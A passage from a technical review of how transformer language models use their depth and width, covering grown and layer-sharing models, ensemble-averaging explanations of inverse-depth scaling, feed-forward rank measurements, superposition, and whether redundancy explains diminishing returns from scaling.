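Kapl and colleagues had more success with models that become deeper during training. Each model started with 4 layers, and they repeatedly inserted 4 more in the middle, copied from existing layers, until it reached its full depth. The copies then developed separately. They used an existing version of this method, MIDAS, and their own variant, LIDAS, which differs slightly in which layers it copies. Because the models were shallow early on, training them took a little over three-quarters of the compute needed to train an ordinary model for the same number of steps.

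The results for the models with 1.7 billion parameters and 24 layers were:

| Method | Loss | Maths word problems | Simple reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.96 | 13.8% | 34.8% |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 1.97 | 11.0% | 44.4% |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6% | 47.3% |

The grown models also used more of their depth. On a task that requires looking up a variable's value, the ordinary model nearly reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. The grown models also had higher depth scores. In this experiment, better use of depth came with better reasoning and about the same loss, with less compute.

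Something other than better use of depth may have improved the reasoning, though. LayerNorm Scaling produced a lower depth score than ordinary training, but it improved performance on the simple reasoning tasks more than MIDAS did. LIDAS's lead on maths word problems also shrank from 4.8 points to 1.3 when both models were trained further on mathematical web pages.

The grown models' greater use of depth also involved repetition. Their four-layer blocks kept similar feed-forward weights, whereas the similarity between blocks in the ordinary model was close to zero. Swapping two neighbouring blocks in the middle harmed the grown models much less than the ordinary model, although reversing the layers within a block harmed the grown models considerably. Kapl and colleagues compare this structure to a loop that repeats a short computation. The late layers did necessary work, but much of it may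 have repeated what earlier layers did.

### Reusing the same layers

*MoEUT* (Csordás, Irie and colleagues, 2024) explicitly loops through a group of two to four different layers, using the same parameters each time. Sharing parameters in this way would normally leave a model with too few of them, or make each layer require a lot of computation. MoEUT avoids this by giving each layer hundreds of small experts and using only a few for each token. It also changes the normalisation so that a layer's output grows with the stream, so the same layer can have a similar relative effect early and late in the model.

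In tests of models with up to a billion parameters, MoEUT predicted text slightly better than ordinary transformers of the same size, and much better at equal training compute. Sharing layers seems to contribute to this advantage, because a similar model with experts but no shared layers did significantly worse, although that model also lacked experts in its attention heads.

Csordás, Manning and Potts later examined depth use in MoEUT and an ordinary transformer, each with 244 million parameters and trained on arithmetic. They inspected four example problems by replacing token vectors with averages, as they had done with Llama. Unlike the pretrained Llama models, both models used more layers for later steps of a calculation, and the effect was stronger in MoEUT. An ordinary transformer can therefore learn to use more layers for later steps. Both models used more of their depth when trained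 to predict only the answers and not the questions, perhaps because they no longer had to model unpredictable text.

Using more layers did not always improve the answers. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, MoEUT got 63% right and the ordinary model 48% when both were trained to predict only the answers. When they were also trained to predict the questions, MoEUT still used more of its depth but got 36% right, compared with 41% for the ordinary model. MoEUT's advantage at equal compute was in predicting ordinary text, and we can't conclude from these arithmetic tests that better use of depth caused it.

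## Why do similar layers still lower the loss?

Muhtar and colleagues' models kept improving as they grew from 12 to 32 layers, although a shrinking share of the layers passed the study's test of effectiveness. One explanation is that layers with similar functions make different errors, which partly cancel when the residual stream adds up the layers' outputs. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, the main source for this explanation, reports that the depth-dependent part of the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Averaging errors across layers would produce that pattern, but so would some other uses of depth.

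### Three accounts of depth

In that paper, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues compare three accounts of what extra layers do. In compositional assembly, each layer builds more abstract features from the previous layer's features, for example from syntax to meaning to reasoning. A deeper model would begin with the same levels as a shallower one, then add new ones. Simple inputs would need only the first few levels, so their vectors should stop changing early.

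In procedural assembly, the vector follows a smooth path from the input to the prediction, and each layer takes one step along it. With more layers, the steps are shorter and follow the path more closely, as many short straight lines fit a curve better than a few long ones. In ensemble averaging, many layers estimate the same overall change, each with its own error, and their combined estimate is more accurate than a single layer's.

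Liu and colleagues measured the angle by which each layer turned the residual stream, using 2 million tokens of web text. In the 24-layer Pythia-410M, 99.6% of tokens turned by similar amounts in all the middle layers, roughly 26 degrees per layer. The other 0.4% stopped changing early, as compositional assembly predicts for simple inputs. However, the ones the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents, which many attention heads use as a sink, so their position probably explains the early stop better than their simplicity does.

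The middle layers of deeper Pythia models turned the residual stream by smaller angles, roughly in proportion to 1/depth. The stream's growth across layers can't fully explain this. If every layer added an unrelated update of fixed size, the average angle would shrink only as 1/√depth, so making a model four times as deep would halve the angles rather than reduce them to a quarter. The first and last layers turned the stream by nearly 90 degrees at every model size, so they may have fixed functions.

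These results are evidence against a strict version of compositional assembly. To choose between the other two accounts, Liu and colleagues compared each layer's update with the next layer's. If the updates followed a smooth path, neighbouring ones should point in similar directions, but they were only weakly correlated.

Weakly correlated updates are compatible with averaging, because errors in individual updates can hide a function that the layers share. Suppose that every layer adds a useful contribution of length 1 in a common direction, plus an error of length 3 that is orthogonal to that direction and to every other layer's error. Any two updates then have a cosine similarity of only 0.1. Averaging over 36 layers leaves the useful part at length 1 but reduces the error to 3/√36, or 0.5. However, layers that do unrelated things would also produce weakly correlated updates.

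The corrections that Patrawala and colleagues found between adjacent layers fit the averaging explanation less well, because independent errors would not make layers reverse each other's contributions. If each layer corrects some of the previous layer's error, the errors could cancel faster than they would under plain averaging.

### Why averaging gives an inverse law

Suppose that each of ℓ layers estimates the same overall change, and that its estimate has an error with mean zero and variance s². Each layer adds 1/ℓ of its estimate to the stream, so the final error is the average of the ℓ errors. If the errors are independent, their variances add, and dividing the sum by ℓ divides the variance by ℓ²:

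variance of the average = ℓs²/ℓ² = s²/ℓ

At its minimum, the loss has a slope of zero, so a small error raises the loss in proportion to the square of the error. These errors therefore add a loss proportional to s²/ℓ, which halves when the number of layers doubles.

Layers trained on the same text are unlikely to have fully independent errors. If every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the ℓ(ℓ − 1) ordered pairs each contribute another rs² to the sum:

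variance of the average = [ℓs² + ℓ(ℓ − 1)rs²]/ℓ² = s²[r + (1 − r)/ℓ]

Even a small correlation makes a large difference:

| Layers | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.083 s² | 0.175 s² |
| 48 | 0.021 s² | 0.119 s² |
| No limit | 0 | 0.100 s² |

Going from 12 to 48 layers removes 75% of the error variance if the layers' errors are independent, but only 32% if their correlation is 0.1. With that correlation, 12 layers are as accurate as 5.7 independent ones, and 48 are as accurate as 8.4. No model with this correlation can match more than 10 independent layers, however deep it is. The equivalent number of independent layers grows with depth but falls from 48% to 18% of the total.

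Layers with the same function can therefore be useful, provided that their errors are at least partly independent. This also helps explain why deleting a single layer often does little harm. If the errors are independent and the remaining outputs are rescaled to keep the same total, going from 48 layers to 47 raises the error variance by about 2%, while going from 48 to 24 doubles it.

### The fit to language models

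To find out how the loss of real language models depends on depth, Liu and colleagues split the size term of the usual scaling law into a width term and a depth term:

L = k₁/m^a + k₂/ℓ^b + k₃/D^c + L0

Here m is the width, ℓ the number of layers, D the number of training tokens, and k₁, k₂ and k₃ are fitted constants. The fit used 203 runs from the Chinchilla results that Besiroglu and colleagues had reconstructed, leaving out the 40 runs with the highest losses. The exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The formula missed the observed losses by 0.4% on average, and did equally well on runs held out from the fit.

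The depth exponent is consistent with the value of 1 that averaging predicts, but the range within two standard errors is wide, from 0.6 to 1.8. Liu and colleagues obtained 1.1 ± 0.2 when they counted only the layers between the first and the last. Refitting to 200 random resamples of the data gave 1.01 with a spread of only 0.02. This spread is one-fifteenth of the original fit's standard error, so at least one of the two uncertainty estimates must be misleading.

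The uncertainty may well be wide, because width and depth rise together in the Chinchilla models. Depth grows roughly as width to the power 0.67, so along this trend the fitted depth term falls as width to the power −0.8, close to the −0.98 of the width term. Only models that depart from this trend can separate the two terms.

Such a fit also wouldn't reveal a correlation between the layers' errors. Averaging can't remove the rs² term in the formula with r, and since that term doesn't depend on the number of layers, the fit would count it as part of L0. We therefore can't infer from an exponent near 1 how independent the layers' errors are, only that their correlation doesn't change much with depth.

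The small models in *The Depth Delusion* don't fit an inverse law. Their loss rose between 16 and 24 layers and was still slightly higher at 32 layers than at 16, whereas averaging predicts a fall at every step. The paper attributes this to the training signal weakening exponentially on its way back to the early layers, so that these layers learn poorly in deep models. But it used one random seed and lists one peak learning rate for all models. In the LayerRoPE comparison, which tuned the learning rate for each depth, loss kept falling up to 256 layers with ordinary normalisation. The rise may therefore be due to the training settings rather than a limit on what depth can do.

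The paper's comparison at about 7 billion parameters is less of a challenge because the deeper model was also narrower. The model with 64 layers and a width of 2,816 had a loss of 2.417, while the one with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 had a loss of 2.298. In the formula of Liu and colleagues, the reduced width could raise the loss more than the added depth lowers it.

### Separating a smooth path from averaging

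Procedural assembly also predicts that loss falls as a power of depth, but with a different exponent. When ℓ layers approximate a smooth path, each layer's error is proportional to 1/ℓ². If these errors are independent, their total is proportional to √ℓ × 1/ℓ², or 1/ℓ^1.5. Loss scales with the square of the total error, so it falls as 1/ℓ³.

Liu and colleagues tested this prediction on small residual networks without attention. They trained "student" networks with 6 to 48 layers to reproduce the output of a 128-layer "teacher" of the same width. In one kind of teacher, all layers had the same weights, which makes the vector follow a smooth path. In the other, each layer had its own random weights, so the vector moved like a random walk and left no smooth path to follow. They also tried students whose blocks first estimate the midpoint of a step and then use it to take the whole step, a standard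 way to follow smooth curves more accurately. The fitted depth exponents were:

| Teacher | Ordinary student | Student with midpoint blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights in every layer | 3 | about 4 |
| Independent weights | about 1 | about 1 |

Better steps helped only when the path was smooth. Since the exponent for language models is near 1, Liu and colleagues conclude that averaging is the more likely explanation. The students of the random-walk teachers also resembled language models in their even updates, shrinking angles and weak correlation between neighbouring updates.

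However, the exponent of 3 appeared only after the students had finished learning. Early in training, it was close to 1 even for the smooth teachers. It also stayed near 1 when the teacher put most of its probability on a few outputs, because the students learned too slowly to converge by the end of training. Language models are often trained on such peaked targets, and developers usually stop training them while the loss is still falling. A partly trained model that follows a smooth path could therefore have the same exponent as one that averages. Liu and colleagues set this possibility aside because they were interested in fully trained models, but the Chinchilla models may not have been fully trained.

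The correlation between updates doesn't answer the question either. Successive updates were more similar in students of the smooth teachers than in the other students, but they were still far from pointing in the same direction.

The exponent of 1 in partly trained students also shows that the loss can follow an inverse law without the layers being interchangeable. Each layer of such a student approximates a different stretch of the path, with an error proportional to 1/ℓ. If these errors are independent, their total is proportional to 1/√ℓ, and the loss falls as 1/ℓ. An inverse law is therefore evidence that the layers' errors are independent, and only indirect evidence of functional redundancy.

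### When both accounts hold

A smooth path and averaging can also occur together. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (2022) shows that a residual network may not approach a smooth path as it gets deeper if the functions of successive layers differ abruptly. But *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (Chizat, 2025) proves that a network with randomly initialised layers can still follow a smooth path on average. Each layer's update is a noisy sample of the step along that path, and the noise averages out over many layers.

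For networks with feed-forward blocks, Chizat bounds the distance from the infinitely deep limit, after a fixed number of training steps, by a constant times

1/ℓ + √(m/(ℓM))

where m is the width of the residual stream and M the number of units in each block. The first term is the error of taking finite steps, and the second is the sampling noise. Designers commonly set M to about four times m. The squared noise term is then 1/(4ℓ), which exceeds the squared step error of 1/ℓ² in any network with more than four layers, if we ignore the constants. The loss could therefore fall as 1/ℓ even though the network follows a smooth path on average.

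This is an upper limit on how much the network differs from an ideal deep network, not a prediction of the loss on text. *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* (2026) proves a similar bound, but conjectures that most of the noise cancels when the network converts its final vector into a prediction. If so, the step error would account for most of the remaining error at typical sizes, and the squared error would shrink at a rate closer to 1/ℓ².

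Compositional assembly may also hold in a weaker form. Liu and colleagues suggest that layers form groups with different functions, and that averaging occurs within each group. They gave Pythia-12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", scrambled the landmark's name, and then restored the original vector at one layer and position at a time. Restoring the name worked in a group of earlier layers, and restoring "downtown" worked in a group of later ones. In published results for three other models, the groups take up roughly the same proportion of the layers, as expected if extra depth enlarges existing groups. However, the Pythia evidence comes from a single prompt, which the five smaller models tested could not complete even when it was unscrambled.

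### Averaging in attention layers

The averaging account doesn't explain why layers would come to do similar work. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that attention makes this possible by letting every layer pick out the relevant tokens for itself. Three of the four researchers also worked on the earlier paper, so it continues the same idea and isn't an independent check.

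Their models read a list of inputs, each with a numerical label, and then predict the label of a new input. In the difficult version of the task, the correct answer is the average label of the two most similar inputs on the list. Every layer reads the same unchanged list and contributes 1/ℓ of its own answer. The squared error of the whole model is then exactly

C + (A − C)/ℓ

where A is the average squared error of a single layer's answer and C is the average product of two different layers' errors. Substituting s² for A and rs² for C gives the earlier formula for correlated errors.

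Peng and colleagues point out that the equation implies an inverse law only if A and C don't change with depth. In their trained models, both settled at constant values, and the fitted depth exponents were close to 1 for every input distribution they tried. They attribute the shared error C to the target, which gives half the weight to each of two items and none to the rest. Attention weights change smoothly with the matching scores, so layers can't easily match that sharp split on every list.

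The comparison models used linear attention, which takes the raw matching scores as weights instead of converting them into positive weights that sum to one. Linear attention can't concentrate on two items. The error of these models stopped falling after one or two layers and levelled off far higher. In one setting it was about 23, compared with 1.3 for the models without linear attention.

The layers also seem to compensate for one another's errors. On 10,240 new lists, a one-layer model selected the right items slightly more accurately than a 256-layer model on the easiest lists, but much less accurately on the hardest. A single layer has to apply one selection rule to every list, whereas 256 layers can apply different rules that fail on different lists. These results suggest that layers can perform the same task without being copies of one another.

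The inverse law was weaker when the target was less concentrated. When the target was the average of 16 labels, the exponents were between 0.79 and 0.88. Peng and colleagues then let each layer update the list for the next one, as ordinary transformers do. Extra depth still helped with two labels, but it no longer helped with 16, because the updates gave the model another way to reach a low error with few layers.

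In the main experiments, the layers could not build on one another's results, so the design forced the model to average. The experiments show that separately trained layers can make errors different enough for averaging to help, but not that a language model would use its layers this way without this restriction. An inverse law also does not require attention, since the small networks of Liu and colleagues had none.

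### Bias and diversity

Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity of Transformer Layers*, apply an older result about averaged predictions to existing language models. The result splits the squared error of an average into two parts:

error of the average = bias − diversity

Bias here means the average squared error of the individual outputs, and diversity means their average squared distance from their own mean. If the correct value is 10 and two layers give 8 and 14, their average is 11, which has a squared error of 1. The bias is (4 + 16)/2 = 10 and the diversity is (9 + 9)/2 = 9, so bias minus diversity is also 1.

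The arithmetic is the same as in the attention experiments, with bias equal to A and diversity equal to (1 − 1/ℓ)(A − C). In both analyses, equally accurate layers together lower the loss more when their errors are less alike.

Kamigaito and colleagues also prove that each additional layer adds less new information about the correct answer if the layers' outputs are independent once the answer is known. They don't derive a rate of decrease, so their result is compatible with an inverse law but doesn't predict one. The independence condition is unlikely to hold in a transformer, because each layer's input depends on the earlier layers' outputs.

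Kamigaito and colleagues' clearest test compares two versions of MobileLLM, a family of small language models. Both have 125 million parameters, but one runs its layers repeatedly, which gives it about twice as many steps. Average diversity was 12.2 without repetition and 1.8 with it, while accuracy over eight tasks was 46.3% without repetition and 45.6% with it. They attribute the lack of improvement to low diversity. This fits the averaging account, because a repeated layer is likely to repeat its errors.

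The numbers need some caution because the ordinary model's reported diversity of 12.2 doesn't match its bias of 23.3 and error of 23.0, which imply a diversity of 0.3. The mismatch apparently arises because the researchers computed error and bias from probabilities but diversity from logits, so a model with larger logits can have more diversity without being more accurate.

High diversity is also consistent with both averaging and a division of labour. If two layers each supply a different half of the correct score, their outputs differ because they do different work, rather than because they make independent errors about the same thing.

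### Tests that could separate the accounts

Training language models with the midpoint blocks from the small networks could help show whether the layers follow a smooth path or average. If they follow a smooth path, these blocks should make the loss fall faster with depth. If they average, the exponent should stay near 1. The models at every depth would need to be trained until the loss has nearly stopped falling, since unfinished training can hide the difference.

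Changing the number of feed-forward units per layer while keeping the residual stream's width fixed would test whether extra layers lower the loss by reducing sampling noise. In Chizat's bound, doubling the units in every layer reduces this noise as much as doubling the number of layers. If extra layers help by allowing longer chains of computation instead, adding units to the existing layers should not produce the same gain.

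Comparing different kinds of text could help test the attention explanation. The results of Peng and colleagues suggest that the effect of depth should follow an inverse law most closely when a prediction depends on a few specific earlier tokens, and less closely when it depends on many. If layers only averaged out independent errors, there would be no reason to expect this difference.

Studying models that reuse layers could show where the independent errors come from. Peng and colleagues suggest that looping through the same layers might keep the benefit of averaging with fewer parameters. The MobileLLM results, however, suggest that repetition removes the diversity that averaging depends on. Comparing models with repeated layers to models with separate layers, at the same depth and width, would show how much of the gain requires each layer to have its own parameters.

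## Does extra width add independent directions?

A transformer can grow wider by holding more numbers in its residual stream or by having more units in each feed-forward block, where units are the intermediate results that the block computes and then combines. The added numbers could vary independently of the existing ones or largely repeat them. Measurements of feed-forward blocks suggest that widening adds many weak directions of variation and fewer strong ones, although the training method can change this. Width may also lower the loss by reducing interference between the features a model stores, without adding copies of anything.

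### Soft rank and hard rank

For each token, a feed-forward block computes one number per unit. With D units, the results for many tokens form a cloud of points in D dimensions. If two units always rise and fall together, they add only one direction to the cloud. The eigenvalues of the cloud's covariance matrix give its variance along each of its D main directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares *p*, and two formulas turn these shares into a number of directions:

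soft rank = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

hard rank = 1/Σ *p*²

Both equal D if the variance is the same in every direction, and 1 if a single direction has all of it. The soft rank is based on entropy, like the effective functional rank of heads. The hard rank, or participation ratio, gives less weight to weak directions because it squares the shares. For eigenvalues of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.6 and four times 0.1, so the hard rank is 1/(0.36 + 0.04) = 2.5. Spreading the weak directions' variance over eight directions instead of four affects the two ranks very differently:

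| Eigenvalues | Soft rank | Hard rank |
|---|---|---|
| 6, then four of 1 | 3.41 | 2.50 |
| 6, then eight of 0.5 | 4.50 | 2.63 |

The soft rank rises by 32% and the hard rank by only 5%.

### Widening the feed-forward blocks

Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, trained models of Meta's LLaMA design at three base sizes. At each size, they kept the width of the residual stream fixed and tried eight feed-forward widths, from one to eight times that width. They fitted each rank as proportional to D^β, where D is the feed-forward width, so β = 1 means that the rank grows in proportion to the width.

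| Base size | Soft-rank exponent | R² | Hard-rank exponent | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.88 ± 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.45 ± 0.78 | 0.25 |
| 130M | 1.07 ± 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.60 ± 0.41 | 0.68 |
| 250M | 0.87 ± 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.41 ± 0.67 | 0.27 |

With the exponents for the 130M model, doubling the number of units multiplies the soft rank by 2.1 and the hard rank by 1.5. The hard rank therefore falls by about a quarter as a share of the units. Jha and Reagen conclude that widening mainly adds weak directions, while the number of strong ones grows slowly.

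The evidence for the hard rank is weak. At 70M and 250M, width explains only about a quarter of its variation, and the confidence intervals include both no growth and growth in proportion to width. The measured ranks of the 130M model are also irregular:

| Units per block | Soft rank | Hard rank | Hard rank as a share of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 135 | 14 | 1.8% |
| 1,536 | 442 | 30 | 2.0% |
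| 3,072 | 582 | 25 | 0.8% |
| 6,144 | 1,257 | 53 | 0.9% |

The difference between the two exponents is more convincing than the value of either one. Jha and Reagen also moved the normalisation steps to other places in the network, which gave eight combinations of size and design that trained successfully. The hard-rank exponent was lower than the soft-rank exponent in all eight.

### Why variation is not function

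A direction with high variance may have little effect on the rest of the model. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100, but the block's final matrix multiplies it by 0.01, while another has a variance of 1 and the matrix leaves it unchanged. The first adds a variance of 0.01 to the block's output, and the second adds 1, which is a hundred times as much.

The final matrix also limits how many directions can reach the residual stream. In the 130M model, the soft rank with 6,144 units is 1,257, but the stream has only 768 dimensions, so the block can write at most 768 independent directions to it. The extra units may still be useful, because each output number can combine more intermediate results and so compute a more complicated function of the input.

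Different directions can also serve the same function, as the perpendicular outputs of heads 1 and 2 did in the earlier example, so counting directions would not reveal this redundancy.

In one case, very low rank accompanied poor performance. When Jha and Reagen placed normalisation after each block in the 250M model, widening the blocks from 1 to 2.67 times the residual width made nearly all the variance collapse into one or two directions, and perplexity rose from 27 to 1,428. With the weights normalised, the variance did not collapse, and widening the blocks from 1 to 4 times the residual width lowered perplexity from 28.9 to 24.3. But the collapse could have resulted from failed training rather than caused it.

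### The optimizer matters

The slow growth of the hard rank depends partly on the optimizer, the method that adjusts the weights during training. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (Jha and Reagen, 2026) compared optimizers on GPT-style models with base sizes of 160M and 350M. The hard-rank exponents were 0.29 and 0.46 with AdamW, a standard choice, and 0.82 and 1.21 with Muon, which keeps a few directions from dominating each weight update. The architecture and training data were the same, so widening a block does not have to add mostly weak directions.

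Models can improve without their hard rank growing faster with width. Training with AdamW for 12,000 steps instead of 6,000 improved perplexity, but the hard-rank exponent fell from 0.29 to 0.03. A version of a third optimizer, Dion, reached similar perplexity after 6,000 steps with an exponent of 0.50. Models can therefore predict text about equally well while using added units very differently. These comparisons use one training run per width, and all the models have fewer than a billion parameters.

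The new strong directions may serve rare tokens more than common ones. The 30 most common token types make up about a third of the training text, and the 49,059 rarest make up another third. The hard-rank exponent was 0.26 for the common group and 0.44 for the rare group with AdamW, and 0.59 and 1.02 with Muon. The fits are noisy but consistent with some of the added width going to functions the model uses less often.

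### Wider residual streams in larger models

Comparisons of finished models include larger models but control less for other differences. *When Less is More* (2026) studies models that compress a text into a short series of vectors. The effective rank of those vectors rose from 857 in Qwen3-0.6B to 1,169 in Qwen3-32B, while the width rose from 1,024 to 5,120, so the share of the width in use fell from about 84% to 23%. Llama 3.2 showed a similar pattern. However, compression is an unusual task, and ordinary text prediction might use the width differently.

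*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that the hard rank did not grow systematically with width in eight base models. In the part of the stream most directly tied to the prediction, the hard rank was between 2.9 and 7.2. A different set of prompts raised it from about 4 to about 14, so the choice of text affected it more than width did. Prompts of one kind may not require the extra directions a wider stream provides.

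Other studies estimate intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the cloud. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a peak of about 19 to 22 in six models with widths from 768 to 2,048. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports a range of 5 to 38 for widths up to 4,096, with lower values tending to occur in better-performing Llama models. These results are compatible with a growing soft rank, because a winding line has an intrinsic dimension of 1 even if it bends through a thousand directions.

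How much of the width is used also varies by layer. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) covers 58 models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. In most of them, feed-forward blocks in the middle layers needed more directions to account for a fixed share of the variance than blocks near either end. Designers usually give every block the same number of units, so the first and last layers may have more spare width.

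### Superposition

Added width could lower the loss even if the number of strong directions hardly grows. A model represents features, such as whether a word is a verb or a text is about law, as directions in the residual stream. A stream with *m* numbers has room for only *m* perpendicular directions, but a model can store more features than that by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works because only a few features are active at once, though each active feature also slightly changes the readings of the others.

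Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose that this interference explains much of the benefit of width. Suppose that only feature *j* is active, with a strength of 1, and that every feature's direction has length 1. The reading for another feature *i* should be 0, but it equals the overlap between the two directions, *w_i* · *w_j*. The squared error is therefore the squared overlap. For *n* features in *m* dimensions, the average squared overlap can't be lower than

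(*n* − *m*)/[*m*(*n* − 1)]

which is close to 1/*m* when *n* is much larger than *m*. With 50,000 features, the minimum is 0.00098 at a width of 1,000 and 0.00048 at a width of 2,000. Doubling the width roughly halves the interference, and with it the part of the loss that interference causes.

Interference falls as 1/*m*, so a dimension added at a width of 2,000 removes about a quarter as much interference as one added at a width of 1,000. Returns diminish in this way even though every feature has only one direction and the model contains no surplus copies.

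If all feature directions have length 1 and count equally, their average squared overlap (including each direction's overlap with itself) is exactly 1 divided by their hard rank. Interference, measured this way, can therefore fall only if the hard rank of the feature directions rises. The hard rank of activations differs because it gives more weight to common or strong features. A few such features could keep it low even as thousands of rarer ones overlap less.

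Liu and colleagues tested the idea in a toy model that compresses 10,240 features into a width of 8 to 1,024 dimensions and reconstructs them. When the model stored all the features in superposition, the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to width (with exponents of −0.89 to −1.01 across three patterns of feature frequency). The loss fell faster in smaller models where a few features were much more common than the rest.

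They also trained models with little superposition, which store the most common features separately and leave out the others. The loss then depends on how often the missing features occur. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to 1/*i*^1.2, doubling the width should lower the loss by only about 13%. Here too, returns diminish even without redundant copies, because each added dimension stores a rarer feature than the last.

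A 1/width law does not by itself establish superposition, though. Liu and colleagues note that an earlier theory derived the same law from many parameters that perform the same task with independent noise. The loss curve could therefore look the same whether a model has many noisy copies or none.

### Testing superposition in language models

For real models, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. They examined the final matrix of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. This matrix contains one direction for each token, and there are far more tokens than dimensions. The average squared overlap between directions fell roughly as 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of dimensions, but the data were too noisy for them to fit a line.

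This is good evidence that the final matrix uses superposition, but we can infer little from the overlaps about how training arranged the directions, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*. The measurements also don't cover features inside the network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, similarly notes that the measurements don't identify what causes the loss to fall in the network as a whole.

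Across the four families, the loss fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. Wider models in these families are usually deeper too, so this exponent includes some of the benefit of depth. Fitting separate width and depth terms to the Chinchilla runs gave a width exponent close to 1, but interference and averaging both predict that value.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine superposition across width and averaging across layers in one formula for loss. The formula fits the Chinchilla runs well, but they fixed the width and depth exponents at 1 in advance, so the fit shows only that these values are compatible with the data. They call the evidence from Pythia less conclusive for width and depth than for training time. If the formula is right, then in a model with the best shape for its number of parameters, interference due to limited width contributes twice as much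 to the remaining loss as imperfect averaging due to limited depth.

In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models of 152 shapes, dividing fixed numbers of parameters between depth and width in different ways. They calculated a score that combines how strongly the whole network's output responds to small changes in its input with how much the responses to different changes overlap. Among models of equal size with 10 to 50 million parameters, the shapes with lower loss had lower scores, with correlations of at least 0.95. At 1 and 1.6 million parameters, the correlations were slightly negative. The score would also fall if responses became weaker without overlapping less, so this supports the interference account only indirectly.

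A more direct test would vary model width or feature frequency and check whether measured interference predicts the change in loss. In the toy model, loss is roughly proportional to the number of features active at once, which suggests that extra width should help most on text that activates many features. If extra width helped by averaging over noisy copies instead, there would be no obvious reason to expect this pattern.

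## Does redundancy explain diminishing returns from scaling?

Chen and colleagues propose that redundancy helps explain why each added parameter lowers the loss by less than the one before. They suggest that as a transformer grows, it gains alternative ways to perform its functions faster than it gains functions that only one head can perform. But several other theories predict diminishing returns without any growth in redundancy, and some also predict how quickly returns diminish.

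### From redundant heads to smaller gains

Between the pretrained models Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-14B, the number of heads per layer increased 3.3-fold but the number of separate roles only 2.4-fold. If a head that others can replace contributes less than a head that does something new, each added head should, on average, lower the loss by less in a larger model. Training heads to be more independent might then keep returns from diminishing so quickly. Chen and colleagues add that substitutability may not be the only cause of diminishing returns.

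They don't give a formula that connects the number of roles to the loss, but their data allow a rough test. If repetition among heads were the whole explanation, each added role should lower the loss by about the same amount. Using the whole-model totals estimated earlier for Qwen2.5, the gains were:

| Step | Drop in loss | Drop per billion parameters added | Drop per 100 heads added | Drop per 100 roles added |
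|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B to 7B | 0.245 | 0.040 | 0.055 | 0.088 |
| 7B to 14B | 0.144 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.022 |

The gain per added head fell by a factof 4.3 between the two steps, and the gain per added role fell by a factor of 4.0, so counting roles instead of heads removes very little of the decline. The role totals depend on the three measured layers being typical of each model, but they would have to be badly wrong to change this result. Even the roles that CFS counts as separate seem to add less in the larger models.

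The BERT results agree. The number of roles per layer rose from 7.9 in Small to 14.7 in Large, but the loss did not improve. The models that Chen and colleagues trained themselves offer only weak support, because much of the apparent link between independence and performance depended on the number of heads or candidates.

### An exponent of one third

Returns also diminish if width and depth each limit performance in their own way. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* combines a loss term that falls as 1/width, as superposition predicts, with one that falls as 1/depth, as averaging predicts. A layer's parameters grow roughly with the square of the width *m*, so for a model with ℓ layers,

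N ∝ m²ℓ

If width and depth grow in proportion, the parameter count N grows as the cube of either one, and both loss terms fall as N^(−1/3). Doubling the parameters therefore cuts these terms by about 21%, and halving the terms takes eight times as many parameters.

Growing only one dimension eventually works less well, because the other term stays where it was. Suppose that a model starts with a width term of 2 and a depth term of 1, which is the best balance for a given number of parameters when their sum is 3:

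| Parameters | Sum if only width grows | Sum if only depth grows | Sum if both grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 8 times as many | 1.71 | 2.13 | 1.50 |
| 64 times as many | 1.25 | 2.02 | 0.75 |

Neither term requires the share of redundant parts to rise. Under superposition, features interfere with one another, but no part has to duplicate another's function. Under averaging, layers do share a function, but they do so in small models as well as large ones, and this repetition lowers the loss. Chen and colleagues give repetition nearly the opposite role, treating it as the reason added parameters help less.

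The predicted exponent, one third, is close to the measured one. Hoffmann and colleagues reported 0.34 for parameters, and Besiroglu and colleagues found the unrounded value, 0.3392, in comments in the original paper's source files. Besiroglu and colleagues' own estimate was 0.3478 with a standard error of 0.02, so the prediction is within one standard error of it.

This agreement is partly circular, because the exponents for width and depth come from a fit to the same training runs. If the width term has exponent *a* and the depth term has exponent *b*, the best-shaped models have an overall exponent of

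ab/(a + 2b)

The fitted values of 0.98 and 1.2 give 0.35. Varying the depth exponent by two standard errors, from 0.6 to 1.8, gives values from 0.27 to 0.39. The smooth-path account predicts a depth exponent of 3 for fully trained models. That would give about 0.42, which is harder to reconcile with the estimate of Besiroglu and colleagues.

### How firmly do the data fix the exponent?

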